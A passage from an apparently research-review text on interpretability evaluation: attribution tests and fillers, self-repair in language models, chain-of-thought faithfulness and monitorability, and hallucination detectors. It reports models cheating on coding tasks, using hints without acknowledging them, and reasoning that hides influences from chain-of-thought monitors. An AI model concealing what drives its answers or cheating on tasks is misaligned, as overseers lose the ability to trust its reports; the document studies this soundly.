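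The size of this effect depends on the length of the pattern. Suppose a network uses only 15 steps of the pattern in each class, and an attribution ranks those 15 first and all other steps at random. This attribution is perfectly faithful, but its normalized area would be about 0.59 for a 30-step pattern and 0.38 for a 60-step one. In the datasets where the lengths differed, class 1 usually scored higher even though its pattern was longer, so the networks may have used more of the longer patterns. The normalized area measures how well an attribution finds the planted pattern, which is the same as faithfulness only if the network uses the whole pattern.

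Averaging over the two networks matters most. The table shows each network's degradation scores on the four datasets where the two networks most clearly give opposite results. The scores are averages of the published results over the three methods and two fillers.

| Pattern and what differs | ResNet, class 0 | ResNet, class 1 | InceptionTime, class 0 | InceptionTime, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
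| Sine wave, strength | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Trend, strength | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Pulse, length | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Sine wave, length | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

With ResNet, class 0 scored higher on all six datasets of pulses, sine waves and trends. With InceptionTime, class 1 scored higher on four of those six, in agreement with the planted pattern. The main finding, that removal tests and planted patterns favour opposite classes, therefore holds mainly for ResNet. Each network was apparently trained only once, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the networks' design or from chance in training.

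Changing the filler can also reverse the comparison, even with the same network and attributions. The degradation scores below are for Integrated Gradients on InceptionTime, with trends of different length.

| Filler | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| Zeros | 0.066 | 0.404 |

This reversal can't come from a difference in attribution quality, since Baer and colleagues scored the same attributions both times.

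### When the filler is evidence for a class

A simple model shows how a filler could produce such gaps. Suppose a network adds up evidence from three regions, each of which adds 1 to the log-odds of class 1 in a class 1 input and subtracts 1 in a class 0 input. Replacing regions with a neutral filler, which contributes nothing, would weaken both answers equally. But if the filler also subtracts 1 per region, replacing all three regions of a class 1 input lowers its class 1 score from 0.95 to 0.05, while the class 0 score of a class 0 input stays at 0.95 throughout. Every attribution, good or bad, then gets a degradation score of zero on class 0.

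One way to look for this problem is to give the model an input made entirely of filler. If the filler is neutral, the model should score all classes about equally. Picard and colleagues tried this with an image classifier and found that it confidently named a class for most of the common fillers. They also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the picture similar to the model's training images. Their remedy is to optimise a filler for each model so that the activity just before its final layer is close to zero. Filling the gap with a realistic reconstruction may not help, because if a model recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the reconstruction may put the snow back.

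Even zero may not be neutral in Baer and colleagues' artificial data. They standardised the series, shifting and rescaling the values to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they did this for each series separately, the background around a level shift would be about −0.31 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1, because the longer shift in class 1 raises the mean more. Replacing a time step with zero would then leave a small bump above the background, larger in class 1.

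Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of unfamiliar fillers by setting a network's weights by hand, so they knew exactly which pixels it used. The network counted pixels of certain colours to find the most common one. One version ignored unfamiliar colours, while in the other they disturbed the output, as they might in a trained network. The deletion test was an imperfect guide even in the first version, where the rank correlation between its ranking of attribution methods and the true ranking was 0.61. In the second version the correlation was 0.47. For the insertion test it fell from 0.42 to 0.02, which made that test useless for ranking the methods when unfamiliar colours affected the output.

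Another approach is to choose a filler that is evidence against the model's answer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) describes a metric that takes replacement values from the average series of an opposing class. With two classes, the filler is then always evidence for the other class, so it no longer favours the same class for every input. However, the test then measures something slightly different, which is how much each part distinguishes the input from a typical member of the other class.

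### Fillers in a breast MRI study

A medical study shows what the choice of filler can change. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a network to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and compared seven attribution methods on 116 test scans. The network was only 57% accurate, but faithfulness can still be tested on it.

The three fillers were black, white and the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth option, attention masking, excludes a patch from the network's computation instead of filling it in. The table gives the deletion AUC (lower is better) for the two best methods and a random ranking.

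| Replacement | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The evidence is weak for the top two methods, because they differ by at most 0.010 and their 95% intervals overlap in every row. A paired comparison on the same scans would be more sensitive. The replacement more clearly affects how the methods compare with a random ranking. With black filler, a random ranking did almost as well as the best method and slightly better than HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. With attention masking, HiResCAM scored 0.417, much better than the random ranking's 0.512 (lower is better).

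The black filler was far darker than anything in the test scans, and all its scores are close to one third. This is expected if a few black patches made the network give the same output for every scan. The three class probabilities add up to 1, so averaging each class's own probability over the three classes gives one third, whichever diagnosis the filler resembles. Poolpol and colleagues published only averages over the classes, which would not show whether the filler resembled, say, a malignant lesion.

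### Redundant pathways

Removing a component can also have different effects on different inputs because the model has more than one way to reach its answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two internal components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still produces the answer. If only the first component responded to some unusual inputs, removing it would destroy the answer on those inputs but have no effect on ordinary ones. The first component would still be copying ordinary inputs, so the lack of effect would not mean that it does nothing on them.

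Language models contain similar redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that when researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the model often make up for some of the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model barely distinguished the backups from other heads, with an AUROC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94.

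Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that the effect of removal can depend on the kind of data. They trained 270 small networks to judge strings of parentheses. In the training data, a string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. To see which rule each network had learned, they tested it on strings absent from the training data, which had equal numbers of each parenthesis but in an improper order.

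Li and colleagues then forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly over the preceding symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings changed substantially, and the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24 across networks. In networks with one type of head, even attention improved accuracy on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup pathways compensate on familiar data but become unreliable on unfamiliar data. Alternatively, the networks may have had more evidence than they needed on familiar strings, so they could lose some without changing their answers, and accuracy would not reflect the loss.

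Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after a removal. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false, and gradually varied the signal in one or two important neurons. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly to the size of the signal. Most of these were already opposing the neurons in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakened the opposition, which looked like repair.

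Their account also explains how replacing an internal value can affect two classes differently. Suppose a neuron has a value of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 2 in both cases removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0 does more than remove the difference. Because 0 is below both values, it pushes the model towards "false" in both cases. This works against the right answer on the true statement and supports it on the false one. If the two values were 2.2 and 1.8, setting the neuron to 0 would be an even larger intervention relative to the original difference. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an extreme case of this dependence on the replacement value, in which zeros and values taken from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

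According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a search for the components responsible for a behaviour may return a different set for each kind of input even when the sets are interchangeable. Finding different components therefore doesn't prove that the model works differently on those inputs. One check is to test the components found on one kind of input on the other kind. If they work equally well there, the apparent specialisation came from the search.

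### When a class gap counts against an explanation

A gap between classes needs explaining, but it doesn't by itself show a fault in the explanations. The case for a fault is stronger if the gap persists across several fillers that the model treats as neutral, when the tester removes the same amount from each class, and in each network separately. The same applies to gaps between kinds of data, such as the one Florez-Zela found between PIE and JAAD at equal starting scores.

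Baer and colleagues' artificial data do support the narrower conclusion that these attribution methods can be expected to miss more of a faint or brief signal. With both networks, the attributions found the stronger or longer pattern more successfully on all six datasets of pulses, sine waves and trends. To learn whether the attribution or the network missed the signal, a researcher could remove different parts of the planted pattern and see which ones the network needs. They could use several fillers, and remove parts together as well as singly in case one can stand in for another.

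## Whether written reasoning matters on easy and hard questions

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether this chain of thought is faithful by cutting it short or altering it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) both found that the written reasoning was less closely related to the answer on easy questions than on hard ones. If models are more confident on easy questions, the same contrast might appear between confident and uncertain answers, but neither study's main comparison tests that.

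### Why overseers read the reasoning

AI companies already use monitors, usually other language models, to check models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), monitors have reliably caught models cheating on coding tasks, but models that took their answer from a hint have often not mentioned the hint in their chains of thought.

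*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring to work. One is that the model reasons in text and needs to do so for complex tasks. If a model reasoned entirely in its internal activations, a monitor would have no reasoning to read.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, a monitor may not be able to use it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied how models reason about security vulnerabilities. Probes and ablations gave evidence that the models represented and used the relevant information, yet a monitor with the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common class. In a second study, on factual questions with a hint from an authority, the monitor correctly identified the answers that had changed, but seven kinds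 of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

### Answers that form before the text shows them

Boppana and colleagues studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut each chain of thought at successive points and tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

- A probe read the model's activations up to the cut.
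- The model itself had to choose an option immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the words so far and named the option the model seemed to have settled on, or replied "N/A" if there was no clear sign. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

The easier questions, from a corrected version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, mostly test recall. The harder ones are from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues use the term performative reasoning for cases like this, where the model is already strongly committed to an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed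 to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had given one option more than 90% probability from the beginning and never switched to another.

They summarised the contrast by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.90 to 1.00 and the monitor's from 0.50 to 1.00, the gains are 0.10 and 0.50, and the gap is 0.40. A gap near zero means the activations and the text became informative at about the same pace.

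| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The probe's gap is about 35 times as large on MMLU as on GPQA-Diamond for R1, but only about twice as large for GPT-OSS, so much of GPT-OSS's reasoning looks performative even on hard questions.

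The probes may understate the gap on GPQA-Diamond because Boppana and colleagues trained them only on MMLU. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes' average accuracy was 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, and a probe that misses an early answer makes the reasoning look more genuine than it is. Forced answers need no training and show the same pattern, so the probes alone don't explain the contrast between the two sets. The monitor had instructions to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, and a monitor that guessed earlier would probably have narrowed the gap on MMLU. The measure compares how fast the probe and the monitor improve, so the gap would be zero if the probe stayed 20 points ahead throughout.

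Boppana and colleagues also gave the MMLU questions to smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Averaged over the whole chain, the probe predicted the final answer 55% of the time for the smallest model, 64% to 73% for the middle three and 88% for R1 itself. The questions were the same, so how easy a question is depends on the model.

### Planting an error in the reasoning

Jia and Mu tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer. They took chains of thought that had led to a correct answer, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. In one example, they changed "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8" to 7 apples and a total of 12. The model could then continue with 8 without mentioning the change (bypass), point out that the problem says 3 (self-correction), or continue with 12 and get the answer wrong (error propagation).

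The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The table shows the share of planted errors that led to a wrong answer, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
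| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors carried through to the final answer more often as accuracy fell. The split between bypass and self-correction is much less certain. Jia and Mu used a language model to tell them apart, and rewording its instructions changed the share of bypass among the recovered answers from 4% to 89%. The share of errors that carried through did not change, because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong.

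Even that share may be too high on BBH. Two people relabelled 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the original labels, and they always agreed about whether an error had carried through. An automatic rule had counted 35 of the BBH cases they checked as carried through, but they rejected 40% of these because the rule had marked correct answers wrong. In a random sample of 60 continuations, their labels gave rates of 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BBH. The order is the same as in the table, but the rise may be less steep.

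### Separating difficulty from the type of error

In the first comparison of Gemma's results, the type of error changed along with the difficulty, because Jia and Mu had inserted wrong numbers in GSM8K and wrong statements in the other two datasets. They therefore added the missing combinations of error type and difficulty, using BBH's multistep arithmetic as the hard counterpart to GSM8K.

| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
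|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Wrong statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types carried through more often on the harder task. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to the original number had about the same effect as doubling it and adding 3.

Jia and Mu then fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. These figures overstate the importance of difficulty. In the table, the effect of difficulty is 61 points for wrong numbers but only 12 for wrong statements. The effect of error type also changes sign, since wrong numbers did slightly less damage than wrong statements on GSM8K and far more on multistep arithmetic. The regression could barely detect this crossover interaction because its hardest level contained only wrong numbers. As a result, much of the damage specific to wrong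 numbers in arithmetic was counted as an effect of difficulty.

Comparisons that keep the type of error fixed are more convincing. Each of five kinds of wrong statement carried through more often on BBH than on MMLU, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma was 93% accurate, to 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36% accurate. Jia and Mu consider this range their cleanest evidence.

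The gradient is weaker in the DeepSeek model, which learned from the outputs of a model trained to reason. Jia and Mu treat its low rate on MMLU as an exception to the pattern, but in their tests DeepSeek was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K. If the benchmarks are ordered from DeepSeek's highest accuracy to its lowest, its rates rise as expected, from 2.7% to 5.1% to 16.8%.

Jia and Mu suggest that DeepSeek's training taught it to check its own work. Another possible reason is where they planted the errors. DeepSeek reasons at length in a separate thinking section before writing numbered steps for the reader, and Jia and Mu altered only the numbered steps. If the thinking section was still in the model's context, the model could have taken the right answer from there.

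Accuracy alone doesn't determine how often errors carry through. Gemma on BBH, Llama on GSM8K and DeepSeek on MMLU were all between 52% and 58% accurate, but errors carried through at rates of 40.9%, 12.4% and 2.7%, respectively.

### What "faithful" means in each study

Boppana and colleagues tested whether the text shows what the model has already concluded, while Jia and Mu tested whether the text affects what it concludes. A chain of thought can pass one test and fail the other. If a model writes "5 + 3 = 8" and also computes 8 internally, the text is an accurate record, but the model may still ignore a planted 12. Jia and Mu say that their test cannot rule this out. Similarly, if a model states its answer in the first sentence and then checks it for the rest of the chain, the text hides nothing from a monitor, even if the later part has no effect on the answer.

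Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, connect the two meanings by finding that text written after a model had committed to an answer also had little influence on that answer. They estimated the point of commitment from the activations of nine models. Replacing the text after that point left accuracy essentially unchanged, and cutting the chain there gave an accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting the same chain at a random step.

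A third meaning of "faithful" is that the model acknowledges what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 models hints towards wrong answers and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second classifier, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% and ranked the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first by this classifier and seventh by Claude's judgments. The choice of classifier can therefore change which model looks best, even when the definition of "faithful" stays the same.

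### From hard questions to uncertain answers

The main comparisons don't establish that written reasoning matters more when a model is uncertain, because they measure difficulty for a whole dataset or subject. Suppose two subjects have 100 questions each. In the first, the model is confident on 90 questions, and planted errors carry through to the answer on 10% of confident and uncertain questions alike. In the second, it is confident on 40, and errors carry through on 40% of both kinds. Confidence makes no difference within either subject, but over all 200 questions, errors carry through on 19% of the confident ones and 36% of the uncertain ones.

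Jeripity Venkata (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* The study asked eight models about 200 facts, half about very famous subjects and half about very obscure ones, and showed them documents that contradicted the facts. Across all answers, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.305 with the subject's fame, but among the obscure subjects alone the correlation was −0.005. The models were more confident about famous subjects as a group, but their confidence did not track finer differences in fame.

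Grading the difficulty of each question separately is an improvement. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) graded 150 clinical questions by how many models answered them correctly. It also scored how far the answers depended on the reasoning, and this score rose with difficulty (correlation 0.408). The model MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Only 23 questions were hard, and the paper calls the result exploratory. As Bao and colleagues' results showed, such grades are only a rough guide to a particular model's uncertainty.

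In a secondary analysis, Boppana and colleagues split R1's MMLU answers by confidence. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability from start to finish. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or otherwise changed direction 0.020 times per step in these chains, compared with 0.045 in the rest. This suggests that R1's written second thoughts often reflect real doubt.

But the grouping uses the whole chain. If R1 switches answers halfway through, the probe's confidence drops and the chain leaves the confident group, so part of the difference between the groups comes from how they are defined. Grouping by confidence at the start would avoid this. More than half of the chains on this "easy" exam were not consistently confident, which also shows how mixed a dataset can be.

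The timing of confidence measurements also matters. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether its answer is right. Reasoning can raise the second kind without improving the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had models that work with both images and text reason about and answer the same question several times in a row. After one round, the models already gave their answers a probability close to 1, although accuracy had not improved. A model may therefore end up as confident on a hard question as on an easy one, so confidence measured before reasoning is a better basis for grouping questions.

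Jia and Mu's sample also leaves out every confident mistake, because they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. For Gemma, this left 7,691 of 11,390 questions and changed the mix, removing 14% of the GSM8K questions but 42% of those from BBH. They also planted several errors in many chains, which makes their published p-values too small, but the pattern held when they combined the results for each question.

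*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test by confidence, and its results differ. Liu, Zhang and Lei measured uncertainty for each response and mapped which earlier steps logically support each later one. They defined unfaithfulness as the share of the model's dependence on earlier text that went beyond that support. At the final answer, unfaithfulness rose with the model's uncertainty in every model and dataset, with correlations from 0.330 to 0.796. Over the whole chain, unfaithfulness had no clear relationship with uncertainty.

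This is compatible with Jia and Mu, because an uncertain model may depend heavily on its written reasoning, including parts that don't support the answer. Some of the correlation may also come from how it was measured. Liu and colleagues calculated both quantities from the model's answer probabilities, and when the supporting steps alone make an answer nearly certain, the other steps can do little to change its probability.

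### Hard questions where monitoring still fails

In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that monitoring fails mainly when a model doesn't need its chain of thought, and that necessary reasoning can be monitored. Bürger and colleagues tested this on difficult classification tasks, including one in which models chose among 10 thyroid diagnoses. They deleted one fact at a time from a patient's description and compared how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. From the two rates they calculated

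minimum share influenced = (rate with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact

If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. A monitor should then find the model using the fact in its reasoning for at least that share of correct answers.

Qwen3-8B failed this test. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct answers, and a field that recorded a query about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%, but the model almost never used either in its written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so the written reasoning wasn't a justification for a diagnosis the model had already reached.

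The two facts seem to have had most of their influence by shifting the model's reasoning, without appearing in it. When the researchers kept the earlier reasoning fixed and inserted the facts at the point where the model settled on its answer, the effect was only 7% of the total for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query.

Bürger and colleagues conclude that a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer without needing to mention every influence on that answer. They expect monitoring to work when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on an influence, but they have not tested this. Their tasks were harmless, and their largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to deliberate misbehaviour in larger models.

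Li, Yang and colleagues studied timing by measuring how often a model's internal commitment to the right answer matched whether that answer had appeared in the text. Averaged over nine models and seven sets of questions, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement was lower where the chain of thought improved accuracy more (correlation −0.42), the opposite of what the results for R1 would suggest. This evidence is fragile because it relies heavily on one set of planning problems, and the rank correlation was a non-significant −0.25.

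The measure can inflate scores on hard questions, because a model that never considers the right answer and never writes it gets full marks for agreement. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five models scored below 0.26 and the other four scored above 0.89. A gap that large may reflect how the method reads answers from each model more than how the models reason.

### What a monitor can learn from the text

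On easy questions, a monitor that waits for the text to show R1's answer will often be late, and a probe can find the answer sooner. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they cut the text by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy. Such a probe helps with questions that have a fixed set of answers, but detecting an intention to deceive would need a probe trained for that purpose.

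Jia and Mu's results are more relevant to errors in the written reasoning. If planted errors usually don't affect a model's answer, a mistake in its reasoning may be a false alarm, and sound reasoning is weak evidence that the answer came from it. A mistake is a real warning when such errors usually do affect the answer, but Jia and Mu argue that a monitor then has little time to intervene before the model follows the wrong step. This is a problem for a monitor meant to correct the reasoning as it unfolds, while one that only has to block bad answers can read the finished chain before anyone acts on the answer.

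Models increasingly work with text they didn't write, such as search results or the output of other programs, and a false statement in that text acts much like the errors planted in the test. For Gemma and Llama, such statements would probably do the most damage on the tasks that are hardest for them.

The prompt can also leave the written reasoning with little effect on the answer. In one test, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) added a cue that named an answer. The small model Qwen3-1.7B gave that answer 95% of the time, up from 37% without the cue, and in most of its reasoning chains no step had much effect on the answer. A monitor that treated the reasoning as important because the question was hard would be wrong here.

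Readers may not be able to tell from a model's argument which answer it chose. Jeripity Venkata found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, the similarity between the two explanations averaged 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to judge a document's claim that Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, was a politician. It listed the same three facts about his life under both instructions, but partly accepted the claim under one and rejected it under the other.

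## Why error detectors can fail on confident mistakes

A language model can state something false as fluently as something true. Researchers call such errors hallucinations and build detectors that score how likely each answer is to be wrong. Some detectors are probes. The probes in the previous section predicted which answer a model would give, whereas these predict whether the answer is wrong. To train them, researchers record the model's activations as it gives answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the probes to predict those marks from the activations.

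Other detectors use only what the model outputs. The simplest flags an answer when the model assigns its words a low probability. Resampling detectors collect several answers to the same question and flag disagreement among them. The best-known resampling measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and is high when they are spread across many groups.

Error detectors often work well when a model is guessing but do much worse when it is confidently wrong. A pooled AUROC can hide this difference.

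### Associated and unassociated errors

A model may correctly say that Barack Obama worked in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text. The same association may lead it to say, wrongly, that he was born there. If someone asks where Brenda Johnston was born, the model may answer "Portland" although it has learned almost nothing about her. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the mistake about Obama an associated hallucination and the one about Johnston an unassociated hallucination.

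To sort real errors into the two types, they gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They then blocked attention from the person's name, so that the model could not carry information from the name to the point where it produced the answer. They counted an error as associated if this changed the model's output probabilities by more than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

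Cheang and colleagues tested each detector on the two types separately, using 200 errors and 200 correct answers each time. They also trained a separate probe for each type, on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs.

| What the detector reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
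| Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A second model, Mistral-7B, showed a similar gap. A resampling detector scored 0.62 on LLaMA's associated errors and 0.84 on the unassociated ones.

Page views contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the activations did. The detectors may therefore catch these errors largely by recognising obscure people.

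The gap results partly from how the errors are defined. Unassociated errors depend on the name less than a typical correct answer does, so a detector that uses attention to the name should find them easily. An answer with a probability of 0.9 can also lose more probability when the name is blocked than one with a probability of 0.2, so the sorting probably places confident mistakes in the associated group. But a probe could still have found some other sign of error in that group, and the best one reached only 0.69 even after training on 1,000 examples.

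### Recall and truth

Cheang and colleagues attribute the gap to how a model retrieves facts. According to earlier research, the first layers gather what the model has learned about the person into the activations at the position of the name. Attention in the middle layers moves that information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the answer from it. If an associated error goes through the same steps as a correct answer, the activations show that the model recalled information about the person but may not show whether that information answers the question.

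The activations fit this account. By layer 25, the last-token activations for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, where 1 means they all point in the same direction. Associated errors also averaged about 0.2, but unassociated errors averaged about 0.5. When little information about the person reaches the last token, its activations mostly reflect wording that many prompts share. A probe can learn to recognise this common pattern in unassociated errors, but associated errors lack it and overlap with the correct answers.

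Training the model to decline questions had the same difficulty. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of the questions that had produced such errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That was about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate on questions that had produced them to only 33%.

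The evidence supports the claim that activations *mainly* reflect recall, but it doesn't show that they contain nothing about truth. The best probe's 95% interval on associated errors was 0.66 to 0.72, clearly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The prompts also covered only four simple facts about people, and both models were small.

### The pooled AUROC as a weighted average

For an error detector, AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random correct one. If a share w of the errors are associated, the random wrong answer is associated with probability w. Therefore

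pooled AUROC = w × AUROC on associated errors + (1 − w) × AUROC on unassociated errors

The formula requires a single detector that compares both types of error with the same correct answers. It doesn't work when inputs are split by confidence, because the correct answers are split too, and the formula leaves out pairs that match an error from one group with a correct answer from the other.

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.60 on associated errors and 0.90 on unassociated ones. In the data from Cheang and colleagues, associated errors are 16% of all errors, so the pooled AUROC is 0.85. For the most popular of their three groups of people, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors are 29% of all errors. If the detector does as well on each type as before, the pooled AUROC for this group is 0.81.

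With a pass mark of 0.80, the detector passes on both mixes despite scoring 0.60 on associated errors. It would fail only if associated errors made up more than a third of all errors. If it guessed at random on associated errors, its pooled AUROC on the full data would fall only from 0.85 to 0.84.

This can be checked for the probability of the answer, which needs no training and is therefore the same detector for both types of error. Its AUROC is 0.49 on associated errors and 0.86 on unassociated errors, which gives a pooled figure of 0.80, so a detector that is useless on associated errors scores at the pass mark. The probes' figures cannot be combined this way because each type had its own probe. When one probe was trained on both types, its AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

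Using a detector also changes the mix of errors that users see. Of 100 answers about popular people, 14 would be associated errors and 34 unassociated errors. If the detector flags 40% of the associated errors and 90% of the unassociated ones, and someone corrects every flagged error, about eight associated and three unassociated errors remain. The share of errors that are associated rises from 29% to about 70%. The choice of error mix for the test, discussed earlier, therefore depends partly on whether the score is meant to describe errors before or after checking.

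### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sorted errors by whether the model repeats them. For each question a model answered wrongly, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. They tested detectors on four models, using science and trivia questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
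|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 to 0.54 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Probe | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.89 to 0.98 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly, because the test selects errors on which repeated answers agree. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5. Suppose 80% of correct answers are perfectly consistent and the other 20% vary. A self-consistent error has the same entropy as the consistent correct answers, and each tie counts as half a success. It has lower entropy than the varying correct answers, so those comparisons count as failures. The AUROC is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.40. It would be 0.50 if the comparison included only consistent correct answers.

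The probe's results are more informative because the sorting did not use its scores. The probe also did worse on self-consistent errors, but it still performed well above chance, so activations can carry information about an error that resampling misses.

Reading the answer with a second model helped further. Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

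The problem may be more visible in larger models. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A detector's pooled AUROC would fall on larger models even if it detected each type of error as well as it did on smaller ones, because a larger share of the errors would be self-consistent, which are harder to detect.

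### High certainty despite knowing the answer

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it has answered correctly before. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as known if a model gave the right answer in all six attempts. They then put different text before the question, such as an instruction to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after such an instruction it named the Arctic fox. About 4% to 14% of known answers became errors, depending on the model, the questions and the added text.

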